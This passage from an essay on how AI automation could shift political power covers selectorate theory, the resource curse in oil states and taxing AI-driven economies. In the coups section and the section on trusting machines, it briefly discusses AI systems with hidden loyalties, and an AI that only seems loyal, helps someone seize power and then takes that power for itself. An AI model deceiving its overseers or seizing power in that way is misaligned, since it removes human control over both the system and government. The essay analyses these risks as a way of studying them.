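Supporters also stay loyal because a challenger who promises them a share may choose other people once in power. If the coalition has 100 members out of a selectorate of 10,000, a supporter who defects has only a 1% chance of a lasting place under the new ruler. If the coalition has 5,000 members, the chance is 50%, and the current ruler has to offer supporters more to keep their loyalty.

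Public goods can also pay for themselves, because healthy, informed people produce more and pay more tax. But some of these goods, such as freedom of speech and assembly, also make it easier to organise a revolt, so a ruler who lives off people's work has to accept some risk. A ruler whose revenue depends little on their work, such as one funded by oil, can respond to unrest by taking those freedoms away. Revenue from an AI workforce would give a ruler the same option.

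The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than it first appeared. An earlier book by Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and two colleagues reported that countries with larger winning coalitions did better on a wide range of measures. But their measure of coalition size was closely correlated with democracy, and Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the book's method attributed effects to coalition size that might be due to democracy. When they controlled for democracy properly, 33 of the 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed. The book's estimate that the largest coalitions add almost 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

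Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts what governments provide. A comparison of districts within Tanzania gives them some support. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Tanzania’s Economic and Political Performance* that districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, which they class as private benefits, while districts with larger coalitions got better access to healthcare and more homes with electricity. The districts were all under one national government, so differences between democracies and dictatorships can't explain these results.

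### When armies needed millions of people

Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because it had to live off the land it marched through or bring its food by wagon. Railways made much larger armies possible, and precision weapons later made them less useful. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, tested this explanation of army size with figures for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, using only the years in which a power was at war.

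| Century | Average wartime army | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

The great powers' armies were about two million larger on average after 1859, when railways first played a major part in a war. The share of the population under arms rose by about two percentage points, then fell back close to its earlier level after 1970, around the time cruise missiles became effective. The later fall is less certain because the great powers fought few wars after 1970. Historians often credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army, but Onorato and his colleagues found no clear increase across the powers after 1789.

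A paper by Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argues that to get people to fight and endure war, elites began to provide public goods and took less for themselves. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to voting reforms.

The number of democracies grew from the early 1980s even as mass armies shrank, which suggests that democracy did not depend mainly on them. But rulers still needed workers, taxpayers and officials, so people had lost only one source of leverage.

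In a modern army, a small staff can direct more force than a larger one used to. AI may be having a similar effect at OpenAI, where researchers already hand some of their work to AI agents. But a small staff can still depend on many people elsewhere. A missile crew needs the factory that makes the missiles, and an AI laboratory needs chip makers and power companies, whose workers could also refuse to work. Judging by a company's revenue per employee would therefore understate how many people could stop its work.

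### Whether democracy would survive full automation

In 2021 the researcher Ben Garfinkel asked whether automation would remove the conditions that had allowed democracy to spread. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two centuries nearly all of them were dictatorships. As Trammell and Patel summarise the argument, industrialisation gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise, and if AI takes that economic power away, workers will lose their political power too.

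Industrialisation may also have made democracy less frightening to the rich. Voters can divide a landowner's estate into small farms without losing much of its value, but a car factory would lose much of its value if it were divided. Factory owners also need educated workers, so they benefit from the schools that voters want.

Full automation would reverse much of this. The rich would no longer need an educated workforce, and people living on state payments might demand much more redistribution. The rich would stand to lose more under democracy, and ending it would be less risky for them.

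The long history of dictatorship is fairly weak evidence for this argument, because earlier societies were also poor and mostly illiterate, and automation would not make people illiterate again. The claim that people would lose their leverage is stronger because it doesn't depend on history repeating itself. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) also argues that the unusual conditions behind modern democracy may not last, and that signs of decline are already visible.

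A simple bargaining rule, meant only as an illustration, combines these arguments. People can extract at most what the ruler would lose from their refusal or from repressing them, whichever is smaller. If they demand more, the ruler is better off letting them refuse or using force, depending on which causes the smaller loss.

Suppose the owner in the 100-person economy is also the ruler and can take any of the output. In the table, the costs of refusal come from the walkouts above. The costs of repression, 600 with human guards and 5 with machines, are invented.

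| What machines can do | Cost of refusal | Cost of repression | Most that people can extract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the civilian work | 1,791 | 600 | 600 |
| All civilian work | 99 | 600 | 99 |
| All civilian work and the guards' job | 99 | 5 | 5 |

In the first row, people can't get everything their work is worth, because the ruler would use force before giving them that much. In the second row, the guards still have leverage, but the ruler would rather let everyone else stop working than pay them more than 99. By the last row, people have almost nothing to bargain with, even though output is five times as high as in the first.

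If machines learned the guards' job first, the limit under the rule would be 5 even while the ruler still needed people's work. In practice, repression would then also lose the ruler some of that work, because people in jail produce nothing and frightened people may work badly. Automating civilian work can therefore reduce the ruler's losses from repression, even if the police get no new equipment, because machines can do the work instead.

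In a model by Acemoglu and co-authors, described in *AI Behavioral Science* (2025), automation and repression are also complements, so more of one makes the other more worthwhile. The political scientist Carles Boix writes in *AI and democracy* that AI also seems to directly strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people.

The rule also assumes that people can act together. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), by the independent researcher Murat Ova, models a revolt that people join only if they expect enough others to join. Someone reading a personalised feed can't tell who else has seen the same message, as they could at a speech in a city square, so many people could share a grievance without any of them acting on it. But people also use online networks to organise, so the overall effect could be to make collective action either harder or easier.

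### If AI obeyed only one person

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies this reasoning to seizures of power. Even dictators now rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, but advanced AI systems that obey one person or a small group could replace them all. A leader has to keep persuading human supporters, because a soldier who carries out one order may refuse a worse one later. An obedient AI workforce would not need this persuasion.

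*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about dictators. In terms of selectorate theory, the winning coalition could shrink to just the ruler.

Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen even in established democracies, where coups have been rare. They also worry about AI systems with hidden loyalties, and about a few people having sole access to the most powerful systems. Someone who took power with the help of human allies could later replace those allies too.

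All of this would require AI far more capable than anything available when they wrote. Most of the danger from loyal systems would arise only after governments and armies had begun using them in important roles. They do not expect AI to obey leaders blindly by default, because there would be pressure to make it follow the law. But leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, such as getting their policies carried out, and a government in a hurry might not settle what a system should do when a leader's orders conflict with the law. A leader could therefore end up with an obedient workforce without having planned to seize power.

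### Power without being needed for work

Trammell and Patel think people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work. The ability to disrupt things also gives people leverage, and it might be spread widely even when economic power is not. They compare the problem to physical fitness. Physical work used to keep people fit, and obesity rose when it became less common. The remedy was to go to the gym rather than bring back physical work. Similarly, a society might have to share power deliberately once work no longer spread it automatically.

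Under the bargaining rule, people who added nothing to output could still make it more damaging for the government to refuse their demands if they were able to cause disruption. But that ability would not necessarily make repression harder, and it would give the government another reason to use force. Trammell and Patel themselves accept that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress.

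A strike usually needs many people, so it favours widely shared grievances. With disruption, an angry individual who could do serious damage alone might have as much leverage as a million reasonable people. Large protests also need many people, but a government with machines to police them would find them easier to ignore.

### People who would have to agree to their own replacement

A ruler can't simply dismiss the generals, judges and officials before the machines that would replace them are in place, and the ruler needs many of the same people to approve those machines, buy them and put them to work. These people have a strong reason to object. If a winning coalition of 100 is about to shrink to 10, 90 members will lose their places, and members may not know who will be among them.

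Forethought hopes that powerful people will keep one another in check because none of them can be sure of ending up in charge, so they would all benefit from agreeing on protections in advance.

Such an agreement could be hard to maintain. Armies and companies compete, and one that refuses to automate may fall behind. A ruler can offer officials generous pensions, or replace them a few at a time so that they never resist together. Even if the agreement held, generals and executives might protect only their own power. Twenty people who check one another are safer than one person with total control, but they could still ignore everyone else.

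### Whether rulers and owners could trust their machines

A ruler who replaces people with AI also has to trust the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI would make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. Governments usually control people by threatening to punish them, which may not work on an AI agent. A regime could end up with both agents that break its laws and a growing number of citizens angry that nobody needs their work.

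This might discourage a cautious ruler, but a reckless or overconfident one could go ahead anyway. Forethought notes that people are less likely to rely on AI for a coup if it is obviously disobedient. An AI that only seemed loyal might help someone take power and then take that power for itself, and everyone else would still have lost control.

A careful ruler could employ people to inspect the machines, but those inspectors would have some leverage, because they could refuse to approve a system or warn others about it. There would be far fewer inspectors than there had been soldiers, though, and the ruler could choose them for their loyalty.

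## Whether states neglect people they do not need: evidence from oil-rich countries

A ruler with machines to do the work and keep order would have little to fear from the public, but might still have reasons to look after it. One is tax revenue, since healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI would remove this reason. They base their warning on countries that live off oil and minerals, where they think many governments neglect their people because they don't need their taxes.

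Drago and Laine give two reasons why states invest in people. People can affect whether a government stays in power, by voting or threatening to revolt, which is a form of the leverage described above. They also bring in revenue. Suppose a year of schooling costs a government $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $50,000. If the government taxes earnings at 30%, it gets $15,000 back, so even a ruler who cared nothing for the pupil would want to fund the schooling. Drago and Laine think roads, reliable courts and safety nets pay off for the state in a similar way.

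Now suppose machines can do the same work, and the schooling raises earnings by only $5,000. The government gets back $1,500 and loses $8,500. It could easily afford the school by taxing the companies that own the machines, but it would no longer profit from building it. Some people object that parents will always want human teachers, but Drago and Laine reply that the state would still have no incentive to fund the schools.

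In the 100-person economy, wages would at first supply half of the revenue from a tax on all income, but only 1% once compute had grown to 9,900 units. Drago and Laine expect competition between states to make this worse, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind countries that let the companies reinvest the money.

The tax motive can't be the only reason states look after people. Governments spend heavily on pensioners, who no longer work, partly because pensioners vote and other voters expect to grow old. Drago and Laine themselves credit growing wealth, which made it possible to help the poor without bankrupting the state, and Enlightenment ideas about the individual. AI would make such help cheaper still. A democracy that lost the tax motive would therefore still have reasons to provide for people, but a dictatorship might have very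 few.

### Where governments get their money

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. They expect AI to make rich countries' budgets look more like those of resource-rich states, with a few companies supplying much of the money. Their figures for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and for three resource producers appear below. The American figure comes from an earlier essay by Drago, also called *The Intelligence Curse*.

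| Country | Revenue source | Share of government revenue | Most that taxes on work could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Corporate taxes | 6.5% | 93.5% |
| OECD average, 2022 | Corporate taxes | 11.5% | 88.5% |
| Norway | Oil | about 30% | about 70% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | Mining | about a third | about two thirds |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil | 75% | 25% |

The last column is only an upper limit, because governments also tax sales and property. Even so, Saudi Arabia can get at most a quarter of its revenue from its people's work. Drago and Laine call all the resource producers they discuss rentier states, but the term usually means a state funded mainly by a resource, and Norway gets about 70% of its revenue from elsewhere.

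The share of revenue from corporate taxes could also fail to show the change. If competition held AI developers' margins to 1%, as in Goldstein and Salib's scenario, they would have little profit to tax. A government could then lose its revenue from taxes on wages without gaining much from AI companies, unless it found a way to tax the owners of chips, power plants and land.

### Whether oil keeps dictators in power

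The resource curse is the idea that natural wealth can harm a country. The Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Decades of war and misrule also contributed to this poverty, so one country's experience isn't enough to establish the effect of the minerals.

Many researchers have compared large numbers of countries instead, but they have mostly studied democracy rather than how well governments provide for people. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to compare each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. After allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's earlier score, he estimated that a country as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria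 or Kuwait would lose 1.5 points.

The estimated damage was much smaller in richer countries. In Ross's model, an oilfield that exports $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income is $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score. Ross notes that farming employs more people than oil and brings the state less money, which fits the idea that the harm comes from revenue that requires few workers.

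However, oil countries might differ from other countries in ways that Ross's measures did not capture. To account for this, Ross also compared each country with itself over time. He reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was then no longer statistically significant.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tracked resource income and democracy over time in 53 countries that relied on natural resources, using data going back to 1800. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to fall in only 8 of these countries. It rose in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no evidence that resource income weakened democracy in a wider group of 163 countries.

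Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed these data in *The Big Oil Change* and objected that a country's own history can't show how it would have developed without oil. Many oil producers became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster in the same direction.

They also argued that most of the two centuries had little relevance to the question. No country produced even $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies took most of the oil profits in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

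The table gives the chance that a country became democratic in any one year. Oil producers are countries with more than $100 of oil income per person, and major producers are those with more than $500.

| Period | Without oil | Oil producers | Major producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

At the rates in the last row, a country without oil would have about a 53% chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, compared with 27% for an oil producer and 14% for a major producer. Over the whole period the differences nearly disappear, which helps explain why Haber and Menaldo found no effect.

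The effect looks smaller once Andersen and Ross allow for other differences between countries. If they date the change to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If they date it to 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. They think both figures are too low, because their model includes democracies, where oil seems to have no effect on average. But even among oil-rich dictatorships after 1984, they estimate that oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in scores. They also admit they can't prove that the takeovers of the 1970s caused the change.

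Later work mostly supports a curse of this limited kind. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, cites an analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies, which found that oil had a negative effect on democracy. He also argues that companies explore less in badly governed countries, so the effect of bad government on oil production would tend to hide a curse rather than falsely suggest one.

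Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, attribute the apparent global pattern to particular historical events in the Middle East and North Africa. If they are right, the pattern is not a general effect of easy revenue, and the oil states offer little guidance about AI. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that researchers may be further from agreement than they were a decade or more earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also see no consensus on whether a curse exists, but they find substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

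### Whether people demand less from a government that does not tax them

The comparison with AI depends on where a government's money comes from, and oil production measures this only roughly. Prichard and colleagues therefore used new data on government revenue in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy* (2014). According to Ross, they found that revenue from natural resources had a large effect on how long dictatorships lasted.

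Ross also describes a field experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia that compared the effects of taxation and windfall revenue. Taxation led villagers to monitor public officials more closely, but windfall revenue did not. This supports the idea that people watch a government more carefully when it spends money they paid in taxes.

Windfalls can lead to misuse of public money even where people vote. In Brazil, when windfall-like federal payments to municipalities were 10% higher, random audits found 10 to 12 percentage points more corruption. In another Brazilian study, towns with more oil revenue reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing. A large budget for schools and clinics is therefore weak evidence that people are getting the services.

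### Why some resource-rich states look after their people

A government can refuse to share power and still provide for people. Ross cites Kevin Morrison's finding that dictatorships with more non-tax revenue spent more on social programmes. Drago and Laine's budget argument predicts the opposite. The claim that such states neglect people is therefore weaker than the claim that their rulers last longer.

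The dictators of Oman and Equatorial Guinea used similar amounts of money very differently. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who put both countries' resource income at slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. Sultan Qaboos ruled Oman throughout, and Teodoro Obiang ruled Equatorial Guinea.

In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109 over the same period, still above the sub-Saharan average of 89. Some of the difference arose before Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began in the 1990s, but about 15 years of oil money had not closed the gap.

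Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil to keep most of the money for themselves and a small circle, unless they face a serious threat of revolt. Qaboos faced such a threat when he took power in Oman in 1970, because rebels were fighting his government in Dhofar province. Under him, Omanis got hospitals and schools but no vote on who ruled them. In Equatorial Guinea, the state hardly developed outside the security services.

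Norway and Botswana set up democratic institutions before the oil and diamond money arrived. Norway had been a stable democracy since it became independent in 1905. According to the economist Steinar Holden, it also had a capable civil service, little corruption and an active press when it discovered oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Botswana held elections in 1965, became independent in 1966 and found its first large diamond deposit in 1967. One party governed for 58 years after independence, but it gave up power and control of the diamond revenue when it lost the 2024 election.

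Two successes could be luck, but Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti. Most countries in the study became less democratic after they discovered oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This suggests that it matters whether democracy comes before oil. That order does not explain why Oman did so much better than Equatorial Guinea, since neither had strong democratic institutions when its oil income arrived. The fear of revolt explains that difference better.

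Drago and Laine doubt that the same fear of revolt would protect people once AI made revolts easier to suppress, so they think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the curse.

Norway is encouraging, but it has never been an extreme case. Its government still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil, and its economy needs its people's work. A government that got nearly all its money from AI would have much less reason to look after its citizens than Norway's government has ever had.

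### Where AI differs from oil

Oil revenue can replace the taxes people pay, but it cannot replace soldiers and officials, as AI could. Even Obiang, the president of oil-rich Equatorial Guinea, needs people to guard him. The warning from oil-rich countries is therefore stronger for AI, because a state that relied on it could need its people even less.

Oil states also have a reason to prepare for a time when they need their people again, because the oil may run out or lose its value. Saudi Arabia is already trying to develop other industries. It has tried to reform its treatment of women at the same time, and Drago and Laine think the two efforts are connected. AI would not run out, and Drago expects each model to be more capable than the last. A government living off AI would therefore have little reason to develop industries that employ people, and this also strengthens the warning.

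Foreign buyers have some influence over an oil state because they can refuse to buy its oil. A country whose machines made nearly everything it needed would be harder to pressure. But AI companies sell to domestic businesses whose customers live on wages, so for a while they might have an interest in keeping people's incomes up. Drago and Laine expect this interest to fade as AI companies increasingly trade with one another, with governments and with the rich.

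Most countries would have to buy their AI from abroad. Their governments could lose the taxes on wages while foreign companies kept the profits, leaving the state with nothing like oil revenue to replace those taxes. Such a government might want to look after its people but be unable to afford it. The comparison with oil-rich countries doesn't cover this danger because those states have money to spend.

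Unlike an oil company choosing where to drill, a company building a data centre can often choose another country. Owners could use this mobility to resist taxes, and governments might put the owners' wishes ahead of the public's. But mobility could also make democracy more acceptable to the rich. Ross cites Carles Boix's argument that elites whose wealth is tied to the ground may fight harder against democracy because they can't move that wealth abroad. Mobility therefore strengthens the warning about neglect but weakens the one about dictatorship. These effects would take time, since existing data centres are difficult to move and new ones need a power supply.

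Who owns AI may matter even more. In Andersen and Ross's data, oil began to hold back democracy only after governments took the profits from foreign companies. Ross also cites a study of five former Soviet states, which found that oil weakened state institutions only where the government dominated the industry. If AI profits stayed in private hands, they might do less to keep a ruler in power. But the companies would then have the power that comes with the money, and voters can't remove their owners. A government that took over the profits to share them would avoid that problem, but it would gain the kind of revenue that has helped dictators stay in office.

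AI would also bring revenue to existing democracies, where the evidence from oil is more reassuring. Some of the studies Ross reviews find that oil makes democracies more stable, while others find no effect or find that it harms only democracies that are poor or have weak institutions. This weakens the warning for rich democracies, at least while their governments still need many people to work.

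Ross notes that short-term increases in oil income have no consistent effect on democracy, but high levels tend to hinder it. Rulers may need several years of high revenue to build up savings and a system for rewarding supporters. A democracy could therefore look healthy in the first years of an AI boom even if its government was becoming less dependent on its citizens.

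## Taxes and transfers when wages no longer carry the economy

If one person owns all 9,900 units of compute in the 100-person economy, that person earns 9,901 and everyone else earns 1. A 20% tax on compute income would raise 1,980, enough to give each person 19.8. Non-owners would then have 20.8 each, the owner would have about 7,941, and the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.98 to 0.78.

The owner would still control every machine, and a strike by everyone else would still reduce output by only about 1%. Non-owners would have about 21 times their previous income, but 95% of it would come from a payment they couldn't defend by striking.

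That is still a very large gain, and governments already know how to collect taxes and send out payments. But they would lack their usual tax base, because most now rely heavily on taxing wages.

### Why taxes on work would fade

About three quarters of American federal revenue comes from work, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes supply 36% of the revenue, and personal income tax, mostly on wages and retirement income, supplies 49%. Anton Korinek, whose wage simulations appear above, and Lee Lockwood are economists at the University of Virginia. Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

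The companion paper by Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, works out the most that a tax on wages could ever raise, as a share of output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the capital share, and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Capital share | Tax rate on wages that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output |
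|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77% | 46% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% |

If 99% of income went to capital, even a tax that took nearly all wages would raise no more than 1% of output. Revenue from wage taxes might not fall in absolute terms if total wages didn't, but it would become much smaller relative to the economy.

### Why a tax on spending also reaches wealth

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxes on consumption to take over first. Suppose a government adds 25% to the price of everything people buy. A worker who earns $100 can then buy only what used to cost $80, just as if the government had taken 20% of the wage. Someone who lives on savings also loses 20% of what those savings could buy. A constant consumption tax therefore works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth. As wages shrink, the levy on wealth provides a growing share of the revenue.

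Such a tax doesn't discourage saving, because it takes the same share whenever people spend. A tax on capital income does discourage it, and the effect grows over time. At a return of 5%, $100 grows to about $432 in 30 years. If a 20% tax reduces the return to 4%, the $100 grows to only $324, a quarter less. If full automation raised returns to 20%, the same tax would leave the saver with 64% less after 30 years.

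Korinek and Lockwood calculate that a consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all current American taxes, which come to about a quarter of GDP. In theory, much higher rates would do no harm in an economy without paid work. If the government shared the revenue equally, consumption would become more equal as the rate rose, and nobody would have a reason to save less. In practice, people would evade a very high tax or avoid it by doing more for themselves. A government might then vary the rate across goods and services, charging more on services it can easily monitor, and add a moderate tax on capital income.

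Switching to consumption taxes might not be very disruptive. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, points out that most rich countries already have a value-added tax, and that American income tax exempts so much saving that for most households it resembles a tax on consumption. Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they have coming in. A government could avoid this by taxing what people earn minus what they save, at rates that rise with that amount.

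A larger problem is that an owner can defer a consumption tax by reinvesting. If the owner of the 9,900 units of compute spent only 100 a year, a 25% consumption tax would collect 25, compared with 1,980 from the 20% tax on compute income. In theory, the government would collect more later because the fortune grows in the meantime, but it would collect nothing from wealth that is never spent.

### When AI systems absorb most of the output

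Korinek and Lockwood think this problem could eventually affect most of the economy. A few owners with everything they could want might reinvest nearly all their income, or autonomous AI systems might use resources for goals of their own. Machines would then build data centres and power plants mainly for other machines. Neither wages nor human spending would give a government much to tax, so it would have to tax capital itself.

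Deciding how much to tax capital owned by AI systems is like deciding how much to harvest from a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own capital of 1,000, which grows by 20% a year after what they spend on their own goals. Each year the government takes a fixed percentage of that larger total and gives it to people.

| Annual tax on the capital | Revenue in year 1 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
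| 4% | 48 | 172 | 706 | 2,906 |
| 11% | 132 | 239 | 461 | 889 |
| 20% | 240 | 166 | 111 | 73 |

At 20%, the government takes more than the capital has grown, so the capital stock shrinks. The choice between the other two rates depends on how much people care about the future. In the simplest version of the model, the best rate equals people's discount rate, which is how much less they value consumption next year than this year. Economists often put the discount rate at about 4%.

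The speed of growth makes no difference in that version. Fast growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the money less, and the two effects cancel out. If people care more about evening out their consumption over time, the second effect is stronger, and Korinek and Lockwood get a best rate of about 11% for capital that grows by 20% a year.

Both rates apply to the capital, not its profits. In the first year, the 4% tax takes 48 of the 200 gain, equivalent to a 24% tax on the gain. Today's corporate taxes could be a starting point, since they already apply to non-human entities, but they would miss much of this gain because a company that reinvested nearly everything could report very little taxable profit.

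Weinzierl asks why AI systems that controlled the economy would let people tax them. The model assumes that the government can collect taxes, so it leaves this unexplained. The same doubt applies to a human owner guarded by machines, who would have as little to fear from the public as the rulers discussed earlier. If people were still in charge, Weinzierl would worry less about taxing capital, because a very rich society could afford to lose some investment and people might accept the system more readily if its biggest winners visibly paid taxes.

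### Taxing rent, including the rent of land

Not all taxes on capital discourage investment. Suppose a company needs a return of at least 8%, its normal return, to build a data centre. If it expects exactly 8%, even a small tax on that return will stop the project. If it expects 20% because it has no competitors, the extra 12 percentage points are rent, and a government could take nearly all of them without stopping the project.

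A cash-flow tax can separate the normal return on an investment from the rent, which is the profit above that return, without anyone having to measure either. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect pays half the cost of a data centre and takes half of what it brings in. If the normal return is 8% and a $100 data centre brings in $108 a year later, the government puts in $50 and receives $54. The company puts in and receives the same amounts, so it still earns 8% on its own money. If the data centre brings in $120 instead, the government receives $60, and the extra $6 is half of the rent.

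A heavy tax on AI laboratories' rents works only if the government also shares their losses, which is difficult to arrange. Suppose ten laboratories each spend $100 on a new model, nine lose everything and one brings in $1,080. The winner seems to have earned an enormous rent, but the ten together have made a return of just 8%. If the government taxed the winner heavily and gave the losers nothing, few laboratories would want to take the risk.

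The American tax system doesn't separate rent from normal returns very well. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists fast deductions for equipment among the tax rules that help fund the AI boom. A cash-flow tax would include a similar deduction but wouldn't let companies deduct interest too. Korinek and Lockwood note that the two deductions together can subsidize machines that a company buys with borrowed money.

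Taxing the profits of AI developers would raise little for now. Ramzanali reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't pay federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Most of the visible rent is in chips, and some of the companies with the least competition are outside the United States, such as TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

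Land is the classic source of rent, because a tax can't make it shrink or leave the country. In the earlier example with land, landowners received 500 out of an output of 1,000, and wages had fallen to 0.05 a person. Taxing all the rent and sharing it equally would give each of the 100 people 5, or a hundred times their wage. But land gets half of the output in that example, while natural resources actually earn only about 5% of income. Trammell and Patel point out that a tax on natural resources can't take more than the resources earn, or nobody would want to own them. The rent could therefore replace only a fifth of current American taxes.

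Land in cities is also valuable because it is near other people, and a tax on it could push the total above 5%. The tax would help less if companies could easily move elsewhere. Tax officials have trouble separating the value of a field from that of its irrigation system. Korinek and Lockwood suggest other things in fixed supply that governments could tax, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can recreate. They also list rare earth deposits, but a heavy tax on those could discourage companies from looking for more.

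### Taxes on tokens, robots and compute

Most proposals for an "AI tax" would tax something easier to observe than economic rent. Korinek and Lockwood sort them by whether they work like a tax on consumption or on capital.

| What the government taxes | What the tax works like | When it would make most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, robot services or digital services that consumers buy | A consumption tax | While people still consume most of the output |
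| Compute or robots that businesses own | A tax on capital | Mainly after AI systems have come to absorb most of the output |

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for token taxes, which would add a surcharge at the point of sale whenever someone uses a model. Korinek and Lockwood think such a tax makes sense for a consumer's chatbot but not for AI that a factory or research laboratory uses. Suppose a 10% tax applies to every sale of AI services. A developer sells a service to a software company, which builds it into a product for an insurer, which uses the product in a service it sells to the public. If each company passes on the tax, a $100 price rises to $133. A company that handled all three steps would pay the tax once and charge $110, so the tax would give companies a reason to merge.

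The effect of a token tax also depends on whether it is charged per token or as a percentage of the price. A tax of $1 per million output tokens would raise the $1.15 price of the popular Chinese model mentioned earlier by 87%, but the $25 price of Claude Opus 4.6 by only 4%. A percentage tax would raise both prices by the same proportion. Either tax could miss a company that downloaded an open-weight model and ran it on its own computers, because the company would never buy any tokens.

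Robots are even harder to count. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

Some people support robot and compute taxes because they would discourage automation. The economist Simon Johnson, quoted in a critical article by the Cato Institute (2026), thinks it is reasonable for governments to consider a compute tax to slow automation. His case is strongest for so-so automation. Suppose a worker would do a job for $75, but taxes on work raise the employer's cost to $100. The employer will then prefer a machine that costs $90, even though the worker would do the job for less. Taxing the machine would correct this. Cutting the tax on work would too, without penalising machines that are much better than people. Korinek and Lockwood accept that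 taxing machines could help while redistribution is difficult and people's work is still valuable, but not once machines can do nearly everything.

### Tax proposals in 2026

Several members of Congress had proposed taxes on AI by the autumn of 2026. In August, Representatives Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee introduced a bill that would tax major AI companies at either 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever raised more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these rates would apply while unemployment was 5% or less and would rise if unemployment went higher. The money would create jobs in areas such as construction, childcare and care for older people.

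The automatic increase would bring in more money just when more people needed help. But the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have given up looking for work, and it can stay low while wages collapse, as they do in some of Korinek and Suh's simulations.

A tax on revenue is also very different from a tax on rent. A 3% tax on the $10.9 billion of revenue that Anthropic expected in the second quarter of 2026 would be $327 million, or nearly 60% of its expected operating profit. Companies with such thin margins would probably raise prices, so customers would pay much of the tax. At that level of revenue, the tax would raise about $1.3 billion a year from Anthropic, or about $4 per American.

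Senator Mark Kelly's bill, introduced in September, would tax digital advertising, the use of AI and AI companies' "excess profits". The excess-profits tax is an attempt to tax rent. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the revenue would go into a fund that starts with $30 billion of federal money. The fund would pay for training, small-business programmes and unemployment benefits of at least 75% of a person's former wage for 26 weeks. These benefits would help someone between jobs more than someone whose occupation had disappeared.

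It is hard to define a unit for the tax on AI use. Leahey (2026) points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but measures it in units of 10 kilobytes of data. The amount of data is a poor measure of processing, because a model may do far more computing to produce a short proof than a long, simple letter.

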